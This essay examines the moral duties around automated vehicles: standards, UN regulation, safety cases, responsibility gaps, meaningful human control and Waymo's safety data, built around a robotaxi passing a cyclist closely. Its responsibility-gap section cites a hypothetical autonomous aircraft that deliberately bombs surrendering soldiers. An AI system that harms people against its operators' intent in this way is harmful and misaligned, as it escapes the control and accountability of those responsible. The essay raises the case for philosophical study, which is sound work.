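# The moral obligations of autonomous systems that affect human lives: accountability, ethics and automotive standards

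## Automated driving, standards and moral duties explained

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all of the driving while switched on, and an automated vehicle (AV) is a vehicle with an ADS. Engineers design these systems to published standards, most of which concern safety, meaning that the vehicle should not injure people. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers debate whether the people who build and run AVs owe others more than safety, and whether anyone could define such duties precisely enough to check that they are met.

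An AV carrying one passenger is behind a cyclist on a town street. It could pass with a small but legal gap, saving the passenger about half a minute, or stay back until the road widens. A crash is unlikely either way, so a tester who counts collisions and near misses would accept both manoeuvres. The tester would have no reason to ask whether it is fair for the cyclist to bear the fright and small risk of a close pass so that the passenger can save half a minute.

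The US road safety agency counted 1,166 cyclists killed and about 49,989 injured in traffic crashes in 2023, according to *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026), and overtaking accounts for a disproportionate share of the severe cases. Researchers who fitted bicycles with distance sensors in several countries found that a substantial proportion of motorists passed closer than the recommended distance.

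Automated systems already face this problem. *CARE Drive* (2026) describes a real drive in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta followed a cyclist for an extended period because double yellow lines prohibited crossing into the empty opposite lane. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 AV experts a similar scene, adding a passenger with an important meeting to reach. Overtaking is legally harder to justify here than on the town street, since it would break a rule, yet only one expert, a specialist in AV law, said outright that the vehicle should stay behind. Several others thought it should cross the line. They mentioned traffic flow, frustrated passengers and the stress of cycling with a car close behind, so waiting is not clearly the kinder choice. The sample was small and partly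 recruited through the researchers' own professional networks, so it cannot settle what is right, but it does show that specialists disagree about a routine manoeuvre.

Suryana and colleagues contrast this with the scenarios in United Nations safety guidelines, such as another car cutting in or the vehicle ahead braking. They call those cases "ethically straightforward" because everyone benefits when the AV avoids the crash. In the cyclist case, interests conflict. A human driver resolves the conflict case by case, whereas a manufacturer resolves it for every vehicle that runs the same software. Himmelreich therefore argues, in *Ethical challenges self-driving cars will face every day*, that a whole city or society has to agree on the answers. He regards the trolley problem, a thought experiment about choosing who dies in an unavoidable accident, as a distraction from these everyday cases.

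### What the system does and who is driving

An ADS continually repeats a short cycle. Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar, laser sensors and maps into a description of the scene, including the cyclist's position and speed. Prediction software estimates where she will be in the next few seconds, probably straight ahead but possibly further out if she steers round a drain cover. Planning software scores the available manoeuvres and selects the best one. Control software then carries it out through the steering, brakes and motor.

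The planning step expresses moral choices as numbers. The vehicle passes if the score penalises lost time heavily and a narrow gap lightly, and waits if the weights are reversed. People choose those weights, or choose the examples from which a learning system derives them. They also make earlier choices, such as which sensors to use. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2018) note in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* that laser sensors cost far more than cameras but cope better with bad weather. A manufacturer that saves money on sensors may be accepting more errors, and they argue that this could be ethically unacceptable where an error can kill. They also imagine a storm in which the radar shows a clear street but the camera shows an obstacle. Engineers have to decide beforehand how the software will weigh the two.

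SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, provides the usual scale for how much of the driving a system does. The scale has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and the term "automated driving system" (ADS) applies only from level 3 upwards.

At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver watches the road, supervises the system and steps in when necessary. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, says that if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving. At level 3 the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 nobody in the vehicle has to supervise or take over. If something fails, the ADS brings the vehicle to a stable stop. A level 4 ADS works only within its operational design domain, the set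 of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the level 4 definition for decades. A level 5 system would have no such limits and could drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

The level of automation affects who decides whether to overtake the cyclist. Several of the experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed expected the human to take the wheel and overtake. That fits level 2, where a driver is ready to take over, but in a level 4 taxi the people on board are passengers, so the decision rests with whoever set the planner's priorities.

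A manufacturer assigns a system's level according to what it designed the system to do, not according to test results, so a level 4 prototype remains level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. The levels do not rank systems by safety, and SAE International describes them as technical rather than legal. It also advises against the word "autonomous", arguing that even the most advanced ADS runs algorithms and follows its users' commands rather than governing itself. J3016 remains the most widely used scale, but Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between its terms and what drivers, manufacturers and policymakers understand or need from them.

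### Standards and regulations

A technical standard is a document in which specialists agree on terms, methods or requirements for a kind of product or process. Two organisations appear often in this field: SAE International, an association of more than 128,000 engineers and other technical experts, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies whose technical committees draft its texts. Their committees wrote J3016 together.

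Standards differ widely in what they contain. J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 39003 deals with the ethics of automated driving. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* summarises another document, which offers guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of level 3 and level 4 systems.

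Companies adopt standards by choice, and ignoring one does not in itself break the law. SAE International calls the use of its own standards "entirely voluntary". In practice, companies can have less choice, because a carmaker may write a standard into its contracts with suppliers, a legislature may refer to it in a statute, and a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

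A regulation, by contrast, is law. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for rules on driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). On 30 July, one of the texts, a draft regulation on the approval of vehicles with an ADS, went to the member states of a 1958 treaty. Under the United Nations (2026) notice, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of those states object within six months, by the end of January 2027. If adopted, it will bind the states that have neither objected nor opted out. A companion text, the Global Technical Regulation, gives its signatories a framework for regulating and validating AVs, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

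The 1958 treaty uses type approval. A public authority checks a sample of a vehicle model, or of one of its systems, against the regulation and permits the manufacturer to sell every vehicle of that type. Other member states that apply the same regulation recognise the approval. Certification is a broader term for a formal statement that a product, process or person meets stated requirements. An independent body may certify a company against a voluntary standard. In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards.

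### Risk and the safety case

Engineers commonly calculate risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. On this measure, a 1-in-100 chance of a harm with severity 1 carries the same risk as a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harm with severity 100. "Safe" means that the remaining risk is low enough to accept. It cannot mean zero risk because, as one expert in the cyclist study remarked, a vehicle that put zero risk first might never move.

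An example with invented figures shows the calculation's use and limits. If a close pass has a 1-in-10-million chance of killing the cyclist, any single pass looks harmless, but a fleet that makes 50 million of them a year should expect five deaths. If each pass saves 30 seconds, the fleet also saves its passengers about 417,000 hours a year. The calculation gives both totals but doesn't show how to weigh hours against lives. It also leaves out that cyclists bear the risk while passengers get the benefit.

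A developer may write a safety case to show that a risk is acceptable. BSI's *Safety case* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. A safety case for the taxi might begin with the claim that it passes cyclists with acceptable risk on city streets in daylight. Narrower claims would support this one, such as that the sensors detect cyclists far enough ahead and that the planner never selects a gap below a set minimum. Test results, simulations and driving records would be the evidence, and the argument would explain why they justify the claims. A critic can then challenge a particular step in the argument, perhaps by pointing out that every test cyclist rode in a straight line.

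A session report from GlobalAutoRegs records that the new draft UN rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The draft global regulation requires the manufacturer to argue that its ADS is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

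An excellent safety case can still fail to address a cyclist's complaint about being frightened by a passing automated vehicle, because its top claim is about safety. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from the industry group MISRA, limits its scope to preventing harm to people. Unless a safety case counts fright as harm, it does not have to explain a pass that touches nobody.

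### Obligation, responsibility and liability

Suppose a company runs a fleet of level 4 taxis, and one of them overtakes a cyclist closely on a wet street, leaving the gap the law requires. The taxi never touches her, but she is startled, swerves, falls and breaks her wrist. Months earlier, a manager had read complaints from other cyclists and kept the gap as it was, because a wider one would have slowed the service.

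A moral obligation is something an agent ought to do whether or not a law or contract demands it. The manager arguably had a moral obligation not to frighten and endanger cyclists to save a few seconds. A legal duty comes from the law. The company met the rule on passing distance, but in common-law countries it may also owe the cyclist a duty of care. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) explains this duty through the standard of a reasonable person carrying out the same function.

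Accountability means having to answer to whoever entrusted you with a task for how you carried it out. If the city licensed the fleet, it can ask the company how the gap was chosen, and the company must answer even if the choice proves defensible. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, for cases where someone deserves blame for falling short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

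A morally responsible person is a fit target of praise or blame. Porter and colleagues set conditions for this: the person helped to cause the event, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The manager seems to meet all of them. A technician who installed the software and knew nothing of the complaints also helped to cause the fall, but could hardly have foreseen it. The ADS caused the pass, and *What's my role?* (2024) describes such a system as responsible for the driving task while activated. "Responsible" here means having a job to do, which does not by itself make the system a fit target of blame.

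Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to undergo punishment for it. To win a negligence claim, the cyclist would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury fell within the duty's scope. She might fail to prove a breach because the gap was lawful. The manager would then be to blame, but nobody would be liable. Conversely, an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong itself. If the cyclist had kept her balance, she would have had no injury to claim for, but the manager would have had the same obligation.

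It is harder to say what that obligation required. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the term "ethical problem" for cases where we do not readily know the right thing to do, and the width of the gap is such a case. Moral philosophers approach it through three main families of theory. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes, so they would weigh the passengers' time against the cyclists' fear and injuries. Duty-based (or deontological) theorists hold that some acts are required or forbidden even when breaking the rule would lead to a better overall outcome, and might say that nobody may endanger a cyclist merely for a passenger's convenience. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character, such as a considerate and patient driver, would do.

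The planner needs a distance in centimetres, which none of these theories provides. Holstein and colleagues observe that programming moral principles into a vehicle turns a dilemma into an engineering problem without solving it. The company, its engineers and its regulators therefore have to settle who owes the cyclist a duty, what that duty includes beyond not hitting her, and how anyone outside the company could check that its taxis fulfil it.

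## Who can owe a duty when a machine is driving

The taxi that startled the cyclist had no driver. The ADS steered it, but several other parties influenced how it passed. Designers chose how the planner trades travel time against passing distance. The company decided to sell or run taxis with that planner and read the complaints. An operator, which may be the same company or a separate firm, chose the streets and hours. A remote supervisor may have been monitoring the taxi along with several others. The state licensed the fleet and wrote the law on passing distance.

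ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), better known as ISO 39003, sorts the interested parties into producers, sellers, owners and operators, and government agencies with others. Under the standard, manufacturers are responsible to other road users as well as customers, and share that responsibility with their suppliers. The clause on operators covers traffic data and running the road network, but not what a fleet operator owes a cyclist. The machine is not listed as an interested party. ISO deals with it in Annex C, on responsibility, which offers information rather than requirements.

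### What a moral agent needs

A moral agent is someone who can have moral duties and deserve blame for breaking them. A baby is not a moral agent, although adults owe it a great deal. Philosophers disagree about what makes a being a moral agent, but they often cite three conditions. The agent must understand what its act means for the people affected. It must have control, which Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes as knowing the facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. And it must be sensitive to reasons, so that it can recognize a reason against an act and refrain because of it.

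An ADS has something like control, since it selects one manoeuvre from several. It may also leave more room when a cyclist wobbles, but it does so because of the weights in its planner. If the designers had given wobbling no weight, the taxi would pass a wobbling child as closely as it passes a bollard, whereas a human chauffeur instructed to drive that way could refuse.

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms lack the feeling that moral agency requires. Her title refers to imaginary beings that act exactly as moral people do but experience nothing. She thinks algorithms are partly like these beings, and that neither can understand what it means to hurt someone, because that requires knowing what pain is like. On her account, a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping is following an instruction. It does not act because the person's arms are strained, since it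 has no idea what strain feels like.

A critic might answer that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. Véliz replies that programmers can only give a machine stand-ins for moral reasons, such as "do not make people cry", and that these go wrong when, for example, a child needs a vaccination. She worries more that the people who build and run the machine will escape blame if we blame the machine instead. That is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it does not prove that a machine could never be a moral agent. She also wrote that you cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, which is harder to maintain now that conversational AI systems often change a plan when a user argues against it. Her case therefore rests mainly on the claim that a moral agent has to feel, which philosophers dispute.

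The dispute matters less for a taxi, whose planner doesn't evaluate objections to its own priorities. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) treats moral agency as a sliding scale rather than a yes-or-no property, but it still locates a machine's motivation to behave ethically in its designers, users and regulators. If that is right, a cyclist who wants the taxi to behave better has to persuade one of them.

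### Accountability without a mind

The best-known argument for counting machines as moral agents doesn't require them to have minds. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) call something an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. They call an agent moral if its actions can cause good or evil. They accept that such an agent may have no free will, mental states or responsibility, and they include animals and organisations as well as software. For example, a search-and-rescue dog does good by finding a lost walker, though people don't think it weighed up its duty.

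Whether something meets the three tests depends on the level of abstraction, meaning what the observer can see. A cyclist who meets the same taxi model every day for a year may notice that it has learned to leave more room. An engineer with access to the code sees a fixed program that the company replaced in March. On this account, the taxi could be an agent at the cyclist's level but not at the engineer's.

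One definition of a good agent is an agent whose actions all stay within a threshold. For a driverless taxi, the threshold might be a minimum gap that widens with speed. This definition appeals to engineers because anyone with a measuring device can check whether the taxi kept to the threshold, without examining how it made its decisions. But people still have to choose the threshold, so the difficult moral decision stays with them.

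Floridi and Sanders then separate accountability from responsibility. For them, an agent is accountable for a good or evil if it is the source of it, and responsible only if it also had the right kind of mental state. Véliz objects that this reduces accountability to causation. A tornado also operates without human help, yet nobody holds it accountable. She argues that being accountable means being answerable to others, which requires recognising their claims.

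Her objection holds for "accountable" as most people use the word. The taxi can supply a log of its speed and position, but only a person can explain why the gap was acceptable or concede that it was not. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a regulator can identify a planner as the source of a danger and withdraw every taxi that uses it from service before anyone has settled who is to blame. Brey (2014) calls such an artefact a "moral factor", a less loaded term for a part of a network that has moral implications without being a moral agent.

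### Authority and responsibility in Annex C

ISO's Annex C arrives at a similar division through different reasoning, starting from who has the power to do what.

The lowest layer is control authority, the ability to control a process and change what happens while it is under way. In an AV the machine has this authority, acting on code that engineers wrote. Above it is supervisory authority, the power to make decisions and plans for a vehicle or a fleet and sometimes to change its goals. A higher person or body must grant this power. At present only humans receive it, though ISO allows that a future design might give it to a machine.

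Accountability comes with being given control, under an agreement that may be written or implied. The engineers who design an AV's behaviour are accountable to the chief engineer, the chief executive and the manufacturer. ISO holds that machines can also be accountable, but only to those who gave them control.

The annex defines responsibility as a commitment to the people in one's care that goes further than rules and contracts. Only humans have it, and ISO judges that attributing responsibility for human beings to a machine is impossible, "at least on the current technological level". Passengers can therefore have confidence in an AV, as they might in a bridge, but can trust only people. The highest level is virtue, or a "higher calling", which is the willingness to do more for others than anyone could demand. The annex describes it as unbounded, impossible to define formally and understood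 only through emotion.

The idea of an accountable machine is the weakest part of this scheme. An AV cannot enter into an agreement, even an implied one, and it loses nothing when someone judges it harshly. Its owners can still inspect, correct and withdraw it, as they can any other equipment. Another problem is that the scheme makes the machine accountable to whoever granted its authority, and the cyclist granted none. Even if the machine owes its makers something, it owes her nothing, so any duty to her has to come from a human being's responsibility.

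Responsibility is the part that ISO describes least precisely. If all of it were unlimited and impossible to define, no one could check whether a company had met it. But the annex separates a professional's commitment, which is limited by the job, from the higher good, which has no limits. A company can write down much of the commitment, as airlines do in their procedures and training, but it cannot do the same for heroism, and inspectors should not expect it to.

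### Pilots, captains and remote supervisors

ISO uses pilots and sea captains to illustrate responsibility. Airline passengers expect their crew to do whatever is necessary to keep them safe, and pilots take that expectation seriously. When an AV's passengers are in serious trouble, ISO expects the humans who manage the vehicle remotely to go beyond the AV's rules, but does not expect this of the AV itself.

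A captain has this duty only partly because she has control over lives. Her passengers also depend on her because they cannot steer the ship or get off, and she took the job knowing they would. She has the training, information and controls to help them. A passenger who holds a master's certificate has an ordinary duty to help in an emergency, but has not taken on the captain's role.

People in a level 4 taxi depend on others in much the same way. So does the cyclist, who never agreed to the arrangement and may not know it exists. A company that sends taxis onto public streets has chosen to put her in that position, which is a reason to think it owes a role duty to her as well as to its customers.

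A taxi's planner has to trade one person's interests against another's all day, often in situations that no rule anticipated. We ask more than obedience of captains for the same reason. It is fair to object that a lift manufacturer is also responsible for people's lives, and that we ask it for a safe lift and proper maintenance rather than a captain's devotion. But a lift does not save its passengers time by frightening people outside it, as a taxi can. For the taxi company, doing more than the rules require might mean acting on the cyclists' complaints even though the gap was legal.

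The heroic pilots in the annex itself fit the comparison less well. In June 1953 Captain Francis Evans, a US fighter pilot, lost hydraulic power while trying to land, with a school playground ahead of him. He dived to hit the ground about ten metres short of it and died trying to eject. In August 1954 William Weiland stayed with his failing jet over Long Island and landed between two rows of houses. He died in the fire, and five people on the ground were injured, one fatally. ISO uses these cases to ask how much risk an AV should accept to protect other road users.

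Both men were protecting strangers on the ground, so their example supports a duty to the cyclist better than one to passengers. But each man risked his own life. An AV has no life to risk, so a manufacturer that programmed it to act as they did would be deciding for the passengers that they should risk theirs. ISO accepts the limit this implies, which is that the vehicle should risk damage to its own bodywork to protect others, but not when its occupants are expected to be injured.

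A remote supervisor cannot simply take the captain's place either. If the taxi is travelling 30 km/h faster than the cyclist, it covers the last 25 metres behind her in three seconds. A supervisor watching ten vehicles will probably not see the pass, let alone prevent it. After the cyclist falls, the supervisor can stop the taxi, call an ambulance and report that close passes keep happening on that street, and she has a duty to do so because she can. It would be unfair to give her a captain's duty during the pass without a captain's view and controls. Designers and managers had months to think about the passing gap, so they bear most of the duty.

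### The responsibility gap

The supervisor's position is a small instance of a problem Matthias named the responsibility gap. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) developed it into an argument against autonomous weapons.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. A machine that learns or decides for itself can act in ways that its makers and users could neither predict nor prevent.
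3. So for some harms it would be unfair to hold the makers or users responsible.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
5. So for some harms there is no one whom it is fair to hold responsible.
6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, no one can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
7. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

Matthias stops at step 5. He illustrates it with a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each crossing was, and uses this information to choose its route. The rover then drives into a hole, though the operator gave no such command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so it must find a way to deal with the gap.

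Sparrow imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and asks whom a court should try. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's answer that we could insist that the commanding officer take responsibility, but would then sometimes blame him entirely for actions outside his control. Sparrow's aircraft has beliefs and values of its own, and he says that ordinary fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical problems that other long-range weapons don't. A taxi that drives where its passenger asks, using priorities its designers set, is closer to the fire-and-forget weapon, so Matthias's version of the argument is the more serious challenge for road traffic.

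Some critics deny that the responsibility gap exists. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by spreading responsibility along the military chain of command, and a taxi company has a comparable hierarchy. The designer is responsible for the planner, the manager for ignoring complaints, and the directors for the targets they gave the manager. Véliz likewise calls algorithms tools and holds the people who create and manage them responsible. The close pass supports this view, since people chose the passing distance and knew about the complaints. But dividing responsibility would not help with a fall caused by an odd interaction between rain, a reflective jacket and a software update if everyone had taken proper care.

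Even there, step 2 is weaker than it looks. The company could not have predicted that particular fall, but it knew that a learning system would make some mistakes, and it chose to release one. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against a given error. In a footnote about lifts, he also grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without adequate warning of the dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It is close to the central issue for someone deciding what a taxi company owes the public, because the company can be responsible for the risk it imposed even if nobody is to blame for the outcome of a particular journey.

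Another way to fill the gap is to have someone accept responsibility beforehand. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose giving a person a prestigious office in exchange for agreeing to answer for what the machine does, even if that person has no other causal link to its actions. A taxi company could give a named director this role. The cyclist would then know whom to approach, and the director would have a strong motive to ask questions before launch. Consent makes the burden fairer, but it does not make the director guilty of something she could not have prevented. The arrangement would be a sham if the office went to a junior employee with no power to stop the fleet.

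Society already accepts such gaps in some cases, and perhaps it could accept this one. Matthias notes that when a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm, we blame no one and share the cost. Taxes and insurance spread the cost of other accidents in the same way. A compensation fund could pay for the cyclist's wrist without a finding of fault, but it would not give her an explanation. Sparrow argues that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it, and relatives of people killed on the road seem to be entitled to the same.

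Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps, which helps explain why no single remedy is enough. The gaps concern blame for harm, people's ability to explain their conduct to one another, public officials' ability to explain theirs to citizens, and the active responsibility to prevent harm. A fund closes none of these gaps, and a named director closes some at best.

The last of the four matters most here, because the argument from Matthias and Sparrow is about blame after a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives trying to rescue a drowning person as an example of a moral responsibility. The bystander has that duty before anyone drowns, whether or not anyone later blames her. Similarly, a company can have a duty to test its planner with cyclists who swerve, even if a later accident turns out to be nobody's fault.

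### Meaningful human control

Designers can also try to prevent the gap. Campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but engineers had no detailed account of what the phrase required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, both of which they consider necessary.

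The tracking condition is that the system's behaviour should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, it should always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Besides having a formal role, that person needs to understand what the system can do, since otherwise they are not really in control of it.

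The conditions come from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully explain them. On their view, responsibility requires guidance control, roughly the capacity to act on reasons through a process that is one's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people carry out through machines. It follows that a company can keep control after handing over the steering, but that putting a human in the loop is not enough to keep it. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, for example, controls very little.

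A taxi can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the company wants cyclists to feel safe, but the planner counts only collisions and lost time. Tracking fails because the taxi does not respond to a reason its makers have, though responsibility may still be easy to trace to a well-informed chief engineer. Now suppose the company bought its planner from a supplier that has since closed, and no one left understands how it drives considerately around cyclists. The taxi may track the right reasons for years, but tracing fails because no one could foresee it stopping.

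Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to turn tracking into design requirements for cars that a human and a computer take turns driving. One difficulty is deciding whose reasons count. The passenger is in a hurry, the operator wants short journeys and the city wants more people to cycle. The original condition refers to the people who design and deploy the system, and the cyclist is not one of them. Her interests count only if the designers adopt them or a regulator makes them do so. Meaningful human control can therefore ensure that someone is able to answer for the gap, but people still have to argue about how wide it should be.

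### What it can mean to say that the system has an obligation

Engineers and regulators will keep saying that "the system must give cyclists enough room", which can mean several things. Taken literally, it means that the ADS is a moral agent with its own duty. Present systems do not meet the usual conditions for moral agency, and anyone who believes that a future system will meet them should have to show that it understands what a fall means to a cyclist.

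A statement that a machine ought to do something can also set a standard for its behaviour, in the spirit of Floridi and Sanders, much as one might say that a brake ought to hold on a steep hill. Used this way, the statement is harmless and testable, but it gives no one a duty. ISO's machine accountability is much the same, since makers check whether their own product does what they specified.

The sentence is most useful when read as shorthand for what people and firms must do. Designers must build a planner that leaves enough room. The company must keep the taxi off streets where it cannot do so, read the complaints and correct the fault. The operator must choose routes with this in mind, the supervisor must step in when she has the time and the means, and the state must check that the others have done their part. Each of these duties falls on someone who can understand and act on it. If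 no person or firm has the knowledge and power to carry out a particular "must", the company is not ready to put the taxi on the road.

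## Which duties go beyond preventing crashes

The taxi company could answer the cyclist by pointing to its crash record. If its taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers would, the company has arguably done all that morality requires, and how much room the taxis leave when passing a cyclist is only a matter of courtesy.

### The case that safety is enough

Death and serious injury are worse than almost anything else a vehicle can do to people. Startling a cyclist, for example, is much less serious, because the cyclist usually recovers within the hour. It therefore seems wrong to give up any lives for the sake of courtesy or clear explanations.

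The harm from delay strengthens this argument. If AVs would cut a region's road deaths from 100 a year to 60, 40 more people die for each year that regulators spend debating how the vehicles should behave. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The study found that releasing a system only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for a much better one. In eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, Dr Slotkin, who treats crash victims, draws a comparison with medical trials, which researchers stop early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo.

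The comparison is imperfect. Patients in a trial have agreed to take part, and any side effects fall on them. An AV's passengers also choose to ride in it, but pedestrians and cyclists bear some of the risk without having agreed to it.

### Waymo's safety record

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state road safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless vehicles by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. Waymo has the most data. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places, a reduction of 82%, or about 841 crashes. The reduction was 95% for crashes that caused serious injury or death, 93% for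 crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% for those that injured cyclists.

Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of fault, using reports that it must file with the US road safety agency. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary across a city. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this increase, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles.

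The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, and it cannot adjust for the time of day. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for Waymo to report a separate result for deaths. Some of the cars also had nobody inside who could be injured. But crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and that figure does not depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo car.

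Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, reached a similar result by another method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer that injured someone. Only three of these crashes involved cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than people. Waymo's larger count includes nine cyclist injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 65.

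There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets, but that doesn't mean other companies' cars do too. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a deployment "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

A comparison like Waymo's would not include the cyclist who broke her wrist, because it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle. Police records also leave out vehicles that were not touched, so the exclusion makes the comparison sound. But it also means that a company's vehicles could startle cyclists into falling without those injuries counting in its safety record.

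Even a perfect safety record would not prove that safety is the company's only duty, just as a surgeon who saves more patients than her colleagues still may not lie to her patients. The argument from lives saved gives safety priority only when it conflicts with something else. When the taxi could wait behind the cyclist for half a minute, nobody's life depends on its passing her, so the company cannot use that argument to excuse the close pass.

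### Who bears the remaining risk

Safety can also conflict with itself, when a change saves some people and kills others. The figures below are invented.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers only | With AVs |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Total deaths fall by 40%, while pedestrian deaths rise by half. Suppose these deaths occur in a region of a million people, all of whom walk and 800,000 of whom also ride in vehicles. The yearly risk of death falls from 120 in a million to about 68 for someone who does both, but rises from 20 in a million to 30 for someone who only walks.

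Although the people who only walk still face less risk than everyone else, and so can't complain that the risks are unequal, they can complain that other people became safer at their expense. Someone who cares only about the total risk would have to give this complaint no weight.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object to judging AVs by net risk alone. They imagine AVs that halve total deaths but double pedestrian deaths, and others that save lives overall but kill more of the emergency workers who attend roadside crashes. They also discuss software that Tesla had to recall because it let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Even if a study found that rolling stops reduced total harm by preventing rear-end collisions, they think many people would still regard the risk as unreasonable because the manufacturer would have automated a breach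 of traffic law.

Waymo's record shows no sign of such a shift, since injury crashes with pedestrians fell by more than injury crashes overall. There is some evidence of uneven effects elsewhere. Of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, but the Tenderloin has one of the highest rates of emergency calls in the country, so robotaxis would meet more fire engines there even if companies treated every district alike.

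### Widening the word "safety"

Koopman and Widen propose redefining acceptable safety so that a system qualifies if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or another aspect of the system. Low net risk would normally be one constraint, and others might cap the risk to pedestrians or forbid rolling stops. The proposal also broadens "loss" to include costs to society, and "risk" to include patterns of losses, so that many small harms to one group could matter more than their sum. If one constraint were that pedestrian deaths must not rise, the fleet in the table would not be acceptably safe, even though it saves 40 lives a year.

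They have practical reasons for changing the definition instead of writing a separate list of ethical duties. They think the standard should state its requirements outright, because companies that care mainly about compliance tend to choose the cheapest reading. A safety engineer may also have the power to stop a launch, which an ethics adviser rarely has.

However, the new definition leaves the hardest decision to whoever chooses the constraints. Passengers are stakeholders too, and if they demand quick journeys while cyclists demand wide gaps, somebody still has to answer the original ethical question of which demand is justified.

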